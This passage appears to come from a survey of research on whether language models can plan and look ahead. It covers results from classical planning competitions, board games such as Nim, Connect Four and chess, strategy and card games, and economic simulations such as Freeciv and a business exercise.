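### Against the best classical planners

The most important evidence on long written plans comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which compares models directly with programs built for planning. It uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 new tasks generated in each, so no model could have seen the answers. The tasks are far larger than those in PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld problems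 have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

Each model received the PDDL files, examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the program VAL checked its plan. Any valid plan counted, however long. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition, and earlier studies of language models usually used LAMA for comparison. The latest version of the paper adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

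| Planner or model | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

A lead of 11 tasks is small, so the result is better described as a draw than a victory, but it still contradicts the claim that language models can't plan. GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps, and several others had more than 200, so these models can also keep track of the position throughout a long plan.

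The results by domain show where the models are still weak:

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
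| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto goals | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning often follows the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. This always works and needs hardly any lookahead. Sokoban has no such shortcut, because a player can push boxes but not pull them, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved a third of those tasks and Scorpion Maidu about half. Miconic also repeats a simple routine, but with up to 470 passengers, so Gemini's losses there are more likely due to the length of the plan.

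Random names hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro much less than they hurt the older GPT-4.1. Gemini solved 231 tasks with random names, down from 245 with the original ones, while GPT-4.1 could no longer solve any of the tasks it had solved before. Gemini's reasoning shows that it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, and its total in those four domains fell from 104 to 97. It never recognised the other four domains, yet its total there also fell by only seven, from 141 to 134, so recognition can't be what kept its score up.

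Renaming can even help when the model writes a program instead of a plan. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write Python programs that choose an action in each position of a given domain. In some cases the programs worked better when the model saw "p2 o1 o3" instead of a fact such as "the dog is at the kitchen". A model that depended on remembered plans would probably not benefit from this.

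These results count against at least the strong form of the first view, and against the idea that long plans inevitably fail. The jump from 20 tasks solved by GPT-4.1 to 205 by GPT-5 favours the third view, and Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning problems is the likely cause. A weaker form of the retrieval argument is still plausible, since all the newer models did somewhat worse without meaningful names, and a model can also remember a general recipe.

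Planners still typically solve these tasks in seconds on one processor, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. Planners also do much better when the task demands the shortest plan. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so the best models in late 2026 could probably do more than these figures show.

### Choosing what to make

PDDL tasks mostly state the final position to reach. In many games, players must first work out what that position should be, then gather and build what they need to reach it. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a role-playing game that has 70 locations, 25 kinds of monster and 208 items.

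A typical task is to defeat one monster. The model has to calculate which weapon and armour would win the fight, given the monster's attacks and resistances. It then traces each item back through its ingredients to the ore, wood or monsters they come from, and adds up the amounts. Finally, it writes the whole plan as code and cannot correct it once the game starts. The plans average about 40 actions at the lowest difficulty and 663 at the ninth.

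In August 2025, Grok 4 solved 91.7% of the 180 tasks, GPT-5 83.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 44.4% with written reasoning and 17.2% without. An extra difficulty level required the character to train its crafting skills first and added attractive items that were impossible to make. At this level, Grok 4 solved 65% and GPT-5 20%.

The breakdown of errors is more informative than the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 22.2% of tasks only because it had chosen the wrong equipment, and 1.1% only because of mistakes in carrying out the plan. For Grok 4, the figures were 2.8% and 0.6%. The better models could therefore manage hundreds of actions, and more often went wrong in deciding what to aim for. This counts against the second view but doesn't quite prove the first, because choosing equipment means comparing many combinations by arithmetic, which a model could do badly even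 if it were good at looking ahead.

Anokhin and colleagues also found that extra attempts did not make up for a lack of written reasoning. Qwen3-8B solved 45% of the easiest tasks without reasoning, given 200 tries at each, and 65% with reasoning, given ten. Adding a second agent that criticised each draft raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 15% to 60% at the third level of difficulty, but a more elaborate team of agents lowered it to 10%.

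### Replanning after a wrong turn

A player who can't see the whole problem at the start has to revise the plan along the way. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this with a game in which the player gets from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. The model sees the target, the titles of up to 50 links on the current page, and a list of the pages it has visited. It has 30 clicks to reach the target.

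| Model | Easy (3–4 clicks needed) | Medium (5–6) | Hard (7–8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96% | 69.8% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 56.7% | 16% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7% |

The models usually began sensibly, by heading for a broad page with many links, such as the one for a country. They had trouble when that didn't work. On the hard set, Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of games, and it won only 10% of those. It won every hard game in which it didn't revisit a page. In one game the target was Rojhuwas, a village in the Rewari district of India. The model reached Rewari, tried the nearby town of Bawal, found no link to the village, and spent most of its remaining clicks going back and forth between Rewari and Bawal. In nearly all the loops that Ziomek and colleagues inspected, the models had written that they were repeating themselves.

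This looks like the gap between knowing and doing that the second view describes. But some of the loops may be a result of failure rather than its cause, since any player who can't find an obscure village is likely to pass through the same pages again. The harness may also contribute, because each prompt contains the titles of earlier pages but none of the model's earlier reasoning, so the model has to reconstruct why it went to Bawal. Keeping earlier reasoning made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. Ziomek and colleagues leave other harnesses to future work.

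The results also offer some support for the other two views. Reasoning models succeeded up to 20 percentage points more often than ordinary models with similar knowledge of which pages link to which, so training in reasoning seems to help. Reinforcement learning on the game itself raised the small Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 22.5% to 67.5% on the easy set but left it at zero on the hard one. That training rewarded single clicks that led closer to the target, so the model got no practice at recovering from a mistake.

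A score of 29% on the hard set is low, but there is no human score for that set, so nobody knows whether a person would do better. On easier puzzles that people had played online, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached the target every time and took fewer unnecessary steps than people, who reached it 98.5% of the time.

### What an opponent would change

A plan for a puzzle is a single list of actions, but a player facing an opponent needs an answer to each possible reply. If the opponent had three replies to every move in a six-move plan, the game could go 3⁶ = 729 ways. Fixed routines also become less useful. Putting every block on the table works because the blocks stay there, whereas an opponent who recognises a routine can prepare for it.

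Checking is also harder, because a checking program like those in LLM-Modulo would have to predict the opponent's replies. Hidden information causes similar problems even without an opponent. Gemini 3.1 was competitive with the best classical planners when it had the complete rules and position, but it usually failed to find a route of seven or eight clicks when it could see only the links on the current page.

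## Can models look ahead against an opponent?

The standard way to choose a move against an opponent is *minimax*. For each possible move, the player finds the opponent's most damaging reply, then chooses the move for which that reply does the least damage.

### Minimax in a game of Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing stones from piles. On each turn a player takes as many stones as it likes from one pile, and in the simplest version whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose a pile of one stone and a pile of two remain. The player to move has three options:

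| Move | Stones left | Opponent's best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the single stone | 2 | Take both | Loss |
| Take one stone from the pile of two | 1 and 1 | Take either one | Win |
| Take both stones from the pile of two | 1 | Take it | Loss |

Taking the single stone would win if the opponent then took only one of the remaining two. Minimax instead scores each move by the opponent's most damaging reply, so it takes one stone from the pile of two.

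Chess engines apply the same rule when they work backwards through a search tree. A position is worth as much as the best position the player can move to if it is the player's turn, or the worst position for the player that the opponent can move to if it is the opponent's turn.

Looking ahead is hard because there are so many lines, or sequences of moves, to check. With b moves available on each turn, there are bᵈ lines of d turns. In Connect Four, where players drop pieces into seven columns and try to get four in a row, b is 7. That gives 7⁴ = 2,401 lines when each side moves twice and about 282 million when each side moves five times. A typical chess position offers around 30 moves, which gives 30⁶ = 729 million lines when each side moves three times. At best, alpha-beta pruning cuts the work to roughly the square root of these numbers. A model that writes out its lookahead in words can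 cover only a tiny share of the lines, so it has to choose them well.

Anyone who knows the following rule can play Nim perfectly without looking ahead. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against perfect play. For example, piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 become 001, 011, 101 and 111, with four ones in the last column and two in each of the others, so the first player loses.

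### Three small board games

Rada and Lisý tested nine models on tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (August 2026). The strongest three were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2. Each played 100 games of tic-tac-toe and 100 of Nim against a perfect minimax program, moving first in half of them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 all played Nim perfectly. Starting from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, they won all 50 games in which they moved second, the only games a player can win against a perfect opponent. At tic-tac-toe, where the best possible result against a perfect opponent is a draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew every game, GPT-5.4 lost four and GLM-5.2 lost nine. Smaller models made more mistakes. GPT-5 nano picked one of the best moves 88% of the time when the choice of move mattered.

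The models did much worse at Connect Four. Their opponent used Monte Carlo tree search, judging positions by playing 5,000 random games before each move, and it played well but not perfectly. Each of the three models played ten games and won none. On average, GPT-5.4 made 10.9 moves before the game ended, Gemini 3.1 Pro 13.9 and GLM-5.2 only 6.2. If both sides play perfectly, the game lasts until the 41st move, so each player makes at least 20. All three models beat an opponent that moved at random every time, so they knew the rules.

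Rada and Lisý conclude that the failures begin in the opening. That is plausible, especially for GLM-5.2, but they did not grade the individual Connect Four moves, so the decisive mistake could have come anywhere in those first ten or so. With only ten games per model, the true win rate could also be as high as 28%. The results still differ sharply from those in the other games. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to learn thoroughly and Nim has a rule that replaces lookahead, but Connect Four has neither advantage. A model allowed to run code could avoid the problem by writing a search program, which would fit the third view.

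### Chess, from legal moves to whole games

A model that knows how the pieces move can still miss the best move, and one that solves puzzles can still lose games. Researchers have tested these abilities separately.

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models of February 2026 could play legal chess without a list of the legal moves. After an illegal move, the model had to try again without being told what was wrong, and a fourth failure in a row lost the game. Google's Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of them came in the first half. A common mistake was to leave the king in check. The weaker models therefore had most trouble once the game left familiar openings and the position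 became harder to track.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on single positions, using 100 new puzzles. To create them, a program plays six random moves for each side, then lets the engine Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. It looks for positions with exactly one best move that the weakened engine missed, and leaves out those where the answer is an obvious capture. In December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40%. Five human players tried 20 puzzles each. Two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, while the other three solved between 40% and 50%. The humans' puzzles were slightly harder than average, so the models were further behind than the difference in raw scores.

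Unlike a puzzle with one move to find, a whole game requires dozens of moves, and one blunder can undo all the good ones. *LLM CHESS* (December 2025) estimated the rating of OpenAI's o3, on low reasoning effort, at only about 758. The much older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played by continuing game records, had reached an estimated rating of about 1700. The tests differed, but the comparison suggests that learning to reason did not automatically make a model good at chess.

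By October 2026, the results were much better. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 by playing them against engines of known strength. These ratings use the scale for fast games on the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Gemini 3.1 Pro would score only about 5% against that grandmaster but would beat most amateurs.

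### Strong chess without search

A model can play as if it had looked ahead without searching during the game. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions and chooses its moves without exploring any replies. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives the network's rating as 2682 and reports about 2630 for a similar network based on the design of the Llama language models.

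The training data already contained the results of search, as it did for DeepMind's model for four board games. Training turned much of that lookahead into pattern recognition. Such a network may also do some lookahead itself, as the experiments on Leela Chess Zero suggest.

Bhaskar and colleagues did something similar with a model that explains its moves in words. Their model, QUEEN, has 4 billion parameters and connects a small language model to Leela's network, so the language model can use Leela's internal representation of the board. In each of seven rounds of training, QUEEN analysed the positions that its most promising moves would lead to. The researchers combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position and trained QUEEN to write that explanation directly, so that in the next round it could judge immediately what had previously taken a step of search.

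QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster and far above those of the much larger general-purpose models. QUEEN could draw on Leela, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. But it could also do so when its rating was 1782, so most of the improvement came from the training. This is good evidence for the third view, at least in a game with a strong engine to learn from.

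### Ten games, 39 models

The broadest comparison is *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026), in which 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI played 147,015 matches across ten games. Five are board games with no hidden information: chess, checkers, Four in a Row (a version of Connect Four), Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. The others are poker, a bargaining game, a word game for teams, a coin-collecting game for teams, and Dark Hex, in which players cannot see each other's stones. A scheduler gave more matches to pairs of models whose relative ranking was still unclear, so the study needed about 62% fewer matches than it would have with a fixed schedule.

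The overall rating assumes that each model i has a strength γᵢ and beats model j with probability γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). It gives every game equal weight. These are the ratings of six of the models:

| Model | All ten games | Chess | Checkers | Dots and Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1648 | 1375 | 995 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1372 | 1076 | 908 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1315 | 1319 | 811 |
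| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1437 | 1328 | 693 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248 | 693 | 1162 | 678 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 | 1134 | 878 | 345 |

Each column has its own scale, and the ratings compare the models only with one another. A high rating in checkers or Four in a Row therefore doesn't mean that a model plays perfectly. With perfect play by both sides, checkers ends in a draw and the first player wins Four in a Row.

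Claude Opus 5 is 441 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol in chess but 284 points ahead in checkers and 333 ahead in Dots and Boxes. These reversals would be hard to explain if a single general ability to look ahead decided all three games, so knowledge of the particular game, or practice at it, must matter a great deal. A general ability may also matter, since Gemini 4 Carbon leads in all three.

Models that write more before each move do not reliably play better. In chess, Grok 4.7 averaged about 30,000 tokens per move and had a rating of 844, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 2,200 and had a rating of 1315.

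The chess ratings can't be reliably converted to a human scale. Gemini 4 Carbon is 333 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, and adding that gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro's Lichess rating would put Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2530, still some 200 points below the median grandmaster. But GPT-6 Astra is 302 points above GPT-5.6 Sol in the same ratings, yet an independent leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, puts it at 1996 after 61 games, below the 2071 that Bhaskar and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol. The leaderboard uses Lichess's scale for slow games rather than fast ones, and the harnesses differ too, so the true strength of the newest models remains uncertain.

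### Games that no model has seen

A model may have read much of the large literature on chess and checkers. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating new games. The researchers, mostly at Princeton with one at Google, wrote a program that combines rules for betting, bidding, swapping cards and looking at the opponent's hand. One game uses eight cards and gives each player ten chips. Between two rounds of betting, a player may look at an opponent's card at a 50% risk of losing a chip. Kings reduce the value of a hand at the end, but a player who holds one may get the chance to swap a card.

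From 2,000 usable games, the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible. Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. The two models in a match then swapped seats and replayed the deal under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra did best, winning 0.72 chips per game more than the average model, but GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too close behind to separate from it. Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 chips per game below the average.

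The most relevant measurement is *temporal contingency*, which Shadarevian and colleagues define as how much the comparison between a player's options depends on what happens later in the deal. They calculated it by simulation, without using the models' results. The best model outscored the worst by 1.8 chips per game in the third of games where later play mattered least, 3.0 chips in the middle third, and 5.0 chips in the third where it mattered most. Some of this increase may only reflect larger stakes. On the eight hardest games overall, the gap was 1.7 times its usual size, or 1.35 times after adjusting for stakes. Even so, the stronger models had the biggest advantage where lookahead should help most.

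For 27 of the games, the researchers could calculate an equilibrium strategy. Five leading models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a move that lost nothing against this strategy in 99.1% of its decisions. The strongest models almost always repeated the same choice in the same situation. This is usually a weakness in a game of bluffing, but an equilibrium opponent does not adapt to exploit it. An opponent that adapted would have gained only about 0.06 chips per deal from the leading models.

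Given these results, it is hard to argue that late-2026 models only repeat games they have seen. The results are weaker evidence about long games, because the generator rejects any game that averages more than ten moves per player under random play. The hardest of the 50 games were also too large to solve.

### When thinking takes time

Looking further ahead takes longer, which carries no penalty in a turn-based game but can lose a real-time one. In March 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues tested models under both conditions in *Beyond Scaling*, using STAR, a two-player war game on a hexagonal grid. Each player starts with the same units and sees enemy units only when its own are close enough. In the turn-based version, the models had unlimited time to think.

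| Model | Win rate, turn-based | Win rate, real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 23% | 73% |

The "Thinking" versions are reasoning models. The two modes had different opponents, so the columns are best read separately. Both reasoning versions did better than their quicker counterparts with unlimited time, but worse in real time. In one comparison, Qwen3-30B Instruct took 492 actions per game, while the Thinking version took 95. A low score in a real-time game may therefore reflect a model's speed more than its lookahead, as it did in StarCraft.

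*TextCraft* (2026) tested 18 models on a strategy game released in November 2026. The highest reasoning effort gave the best results for 14 of them, while a notepad kept between turns helped only three. In GENSTRAT's experiments, the version that used more reasoning also won more chips in all four model families tested, although the gain was statistically clear only for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Programs built for one game

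Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so ordinary minimax does not work, because the value of a move depends on the hidden pieces, and their likely identities depend on how the opponent has been choosing its moves.

Ataraxos, a program by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, combines self-play with search. Self-play trains one network to propose moves and estimate who is winning. Records of these games then train another network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, it chooses a move as follows:

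1. It generates likely arrangements of the hidden pieces.
2. It tries out the candidate moves in each arrangement and plays on for a while.
3. It estimates how good the resulting positions are.
4. It makes the better moves more probable, then picks one at random according to the new probabilities.

Before August 2025, Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the program did not adapt to him. Training it cost a few thousand dollars.

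In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to a similar level in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. They rewarded it only for winning, and training took seven days on four graphics processors. The network then beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

So a program can handle hidden information and long games if it practises enough. But Ataraxos practised on a simulator that makes millions of moves per second, while a general-purpose model has to start from a written description of the rules and can play many other games. The specialised programs support the third view's claim about practice and search, but they don't prove that a language model would learn as much from the same training.

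### Telling lookahead from recall

Gemini 3.1 Pro could not win a game of Connect Four against a fairly simple program, yet it plays chess, a much more complicated game, better than most amateurs. People have written far more about chess, so knowledge probably accounts for some of the model's strength at it. Other evidence comes from chess games that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues analysed with Stockfish. Strong and weak models played about equally well in the opening, where a player can rely on memory, but differed more in the middle of the game. The models' ranking hardly changed when games started from 20 different popular openings.

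Rada and Lisý tested the role of memory by disguising tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to every number and makes the target 30. Tic-tac-toe appeared in only 26% of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's reasoning summaries for this version, but the model chose a best move 99% of the time, slightly more often than in the ordinary game. GPT-5 nano's rate, however, fell from 88% to 79%.

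The better models therefore do not need to see a familiar board. But a model that recognises the disguised game can translate the position back to the original and use what it remembers, perhaps without mentioning it.

A more revealing test would keep a game's appearance but change its rules. Suppose that in the earlier Nim position, with piles of one and two, whoever takes the last stone now loses. The old winning move, taking one stone from the pile of two, now loses. The right move is to take both, which forces the opponent to take the last stone. A model that remembers the usual answer instead of working through the replies will get this wrong. Since this version of Nim is also well known, a serious test would need new rules, as in GENSTRAT.

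Even a correct move in a new position may come from pattern recognition, as DeepMind's chess network shows. Researchers could test for lookahead by collecting new positions in which a tempting move fails two, four or six turns later, and varying how long the model may think. If the model is searching, extra time should help most in the positions where the move takes longest to fail. Researchers could also move one distant piece so that the tempting move no longer fails. A model that had worked out the opponent's replies should then change its choice.

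## Do models invest early for a later gain?

Games about building an economy reward players who first spend on things that produce income, such as cities, factories or research, and later turn that income into points. A player can fall far behind in these games without making a move that looks bad, whereas in chess an opponent usually punishes a bad move within a few turns.

Suppose a factory costs 6 coins and earns 2 coins on every remaining turn, and the game has 12 turns left. Buying it now earns 24 coins, a profit of 18. Each turn of delay lowers the profit by only 2 coins, and there is usually a sensible reason to wait, such as keeping some money in reserve. But after nine turns of delay, the factory only earns back its price. The player loses more if the early income could have paid for a second factory. The mistake is hard for the player or an observer to find because it is spread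 over many turns.

A model might delay like this for several reasons. It might give too little weight to later income (*myopic valuation*). It might lack a fact that would show what to build or how soon (*missed information*). Or it might have the facts but handle so many matters at once that it neglects the investment to deal with urgent ones (*divided attention*). Myopic valuation would fit the view that models haven't learned to look ahead. The other two are closer to unreliable execution, and better software might fix them.

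### Sensible turns, weak economies

Feng, Chen and He (2026), in *SidConArena*, adapted the board game Sidereal Confluence, in which players with different economies depend on one another. Each turn has three phases:

1. Players trade resources by exchanging messages in ordinary language. No player produces everything it needs, and an accepted trade is binding.
2. Each player runs its converters, which turn some resources into others, such as three units of Energy into one of Hypertech.
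3. Players make secret bids for colonies and technologies, which add to what they can produce later. They bid in a currency called Ships. The highest bidder chooses first, and each winner pays its full bid.

Only the value of a player's holdings after the last turn counts. Before then, a position is worth roughly the resources in hand plus whatever the converters will produce in the remaining turns. Winning an auction uses up resources but raises future production, so it is most valuable early in the game.

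In June 2026, Feng and colleagues reported on games played entirely by copies of one model, and on a 20-game tournament between different models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash earned the most when playing copies of themselves, and GPT-4o mini earned far less. GLM-4.7 did poorly, although it is newer than GPT-5.

Most models followed the rules easily, and their weakness showed only over a whole game. In a game the researchers present as representative, the model saved its resources, kept its stock balanced and avoided impossible actions. But it did not buy productive assets early enough for their output to build up, and by the end it had little capacity to turn resources into points.

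The harness prompted the model for a long-term plan at the start of every turn, so its failure was not due to a lack of reminders. However, separate calls to the model handled trading, production and bidding, each with only the information for its own phase. This may have made it harder for the model to plan trades that would help it get a colony later.

The diagnosis comes from reading game records. Feng and colleagues don't report how often the fault occurred, or how much a model would have gained by investing sooner. Their criticism that models overpay for Ships is also debatable. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave three units of Industry (listed value 3) for one Ship (listed value 1). But a Ship can help win a colony that produces for the rest of the game, so early on it may well be worth more than its listed value. A player who never paid extra for Ships might invest too late.

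### Positions that look better than they are

A visible score can make delaying investment look like good play. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) call a pair of positions a *scoreboard trap* when the one with the higher current score leads to the lower final score. In the game of banking and building, for example, a player who always banks is ahead of the best player for the first five turns but loses 36 to 20.

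To find out what a position was really worth, the researchers had computer players finish the game from it between 8 and 100 times, and averaged the results. They counted only pairs with a clear difference. Traps turned up in all eight games they studied:

| Game | Visible score | Share of pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |
| Go, on a small board | Area held | 39% |
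| 2048, a number puzzle | Running score | 31% |
| Freeciv | In-game score | 26% |
| Hearts, a card game | Penalty points so far | 18% |
| Chess | Value of the remaining pieces | 16% |
| Settlers of Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8% |

Othello's rate is above 50%, so the player with more discs usually goes on to lose, consistent with the greedy trap described earlier. The exact rates depend on which players finish the games, and several of the computer players were deliberately weak.

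Most of the study concerns Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization, in which players found cities, research technologies and fight or negotiate with rivals. In 120-turn games against three built-in opponents, the share of pairs that were traps fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last. The score is therefore least reliable early in the game, when players should be investing. Many of these pairs compare games on different maps, where one player may simply have had better land. But when Liu and colleagues compared games from the same starting position at the same turn, 18 to 23% of pairs were still traps up to turn 69.

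In a later test, language models compared two Freeciv positions at a time and judged which would lead to the better result. Five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, were right on only 26 to 34% of the trap pairs, compared with about 80% of the others. Warning them that scores can mislead raised their accuracy on trap pairs to only 32 to 38%.

A result below 50% on trap pairs is less bad than it sounds, because the higher-scoring option in these pairs is always the wrong choice, so anyone who uses the score as a guide will do badly. But the models don't do well overall either. If a quarter of all pairs were traps, GPT-6 Astra would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 75% for always choosing the higher score.

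The models sometimes choose correctly despite a misleading score. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 33% of the Freeciv traps but 81% of the Othello traps. It was right on only 49% of the ordinary Othello pairs, so it may have been applying the familiar advice that fewer discs are better, without weighing each position. Even so, it could disregard the visible score in a game where it had learned to distrust it. Its poor judgement in Freeciv therefore seems to come more from not knowing what brings later gains in that game than from a fixed preference for immediate ones.

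### Rewarding future value

The in-game score is a convenient reward for reinforcement learning because it changes throughout the game, whereas the final result arrives only after 120 turns. But a model trained to raise its current score may learn to neglect investment. Liu and colleagues tried to replace the score with an estimate of how each position would turn out.

CivTelescope is a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained to judge which of two positions is better using 10,800 pairs with known results. It picked the better position in 77.5% of new trap pairs, relying mainly on the description of the player's cities, technologies, gold and units. It was right on 69% of the traps with all the scores hidden, and on 11% when given only the scores.

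Training the judge on real outcomes was essential. In a smaller experiment, a judge trained this way got 61% of the traps right. Another, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments of the same pairs, learned the larger model's mistakes and got 39%.

To turn the judge's choices into a reward, the researchers compared each position with four others whose final scores they knew. If the judge expected a position to beat about half of them, for instance, its estimated value Φ was in the middle of their final scores. A decision at step t then earned

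[Φ(t+1) − Φ(t)] + 0.9 [Φ(t+2) − Φ(t+1)] + 0.81 [Φ(t+3) − Φ(t+2)] + …

with a last term that corrects the estimate using the real final score. Suppose a player spends ten turns' production on settlers, who will found a new city. The present score may not move, but if the judge's estimate rises from 20 to 24, the decision earns 4 points at once.

Qwen3-8B learned to play without written reasoning. It practised first on the last 20 turns of a game, then on the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120. The table shows how many points each stage of training added and how the finished models scored in full games. The two combined rewards applied only in the final stage, to models that had trained with the judge in every earlier stage. In each game, these rewards began with the in-game or final score and shifted to the judge at around turn 35.

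| Reward | Last 20 turns | Last 40 | Last 80 | All 120 | Score in full games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 |
| In-game score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 |
| In-game score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.21 | 22.37 |
| Final score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.15 | 23.35 |

In the 80-turn stage, where traps are common, training with the judge added 77% more points than training with the next best reward. Each model started that stage at the level its earlier training had reached, so the one trained with the judge may have had more left to learn than the one trained on final scores. This could explain only part of the difference, because the model trained on the in-game score had improved as little as the judge-trained model in the 40-turn stage, yet it gained less than one point in the 80-turn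 stage.

The advantage had practically disappeared by the end of training. The model scored 23.35 points when trained on the best combined reward and 23.29 when trained on the plain in-game score. It had scored 7.38 before training, so training roughly tripled its score with either reward.

One reason may be that the in-game score is still informative, although it can mislead. At every stage of the model's own games, the score ranked positions more accurately than the judge did. Between turns 10 and 29, the judge's ratings barely separated good positions from bad ones. A reward for future value therefore worked worst in the opening, when investment matters most.

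### Neglecting a new product with all the facts supplied

A Freeciv player sees only the parts of the map that its units and cities have explored, so a poor decision may come from missing facts. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, used a simulation that makes this explanation much less likely. In Back Bay Battery, a business-school exercise, the player manages a battery company for eight simulated years. At first, an established battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new technology, the supercapacitor, about 20%. Sales of the old battery decline from around year 4. The supercapacitor needs several years of steady research before demand takes off, and the player never has enough money to research everything.

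Each year, the harness gave the model everything a human player could look up, including sales figures, customers' preferences, research results and market news. The model replied with 14 numbers for prices, sales forecasts and research spending, and explained its strategy. Allen and McDonald changed the names of the company and its products so that models would not recognise a well-known exercise.

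The study compared 34 models with 249 business students playing for the first time. The overall score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new product's revenue in the last year. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. Newer and generally stronger models did worse. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all scored below the students' average.

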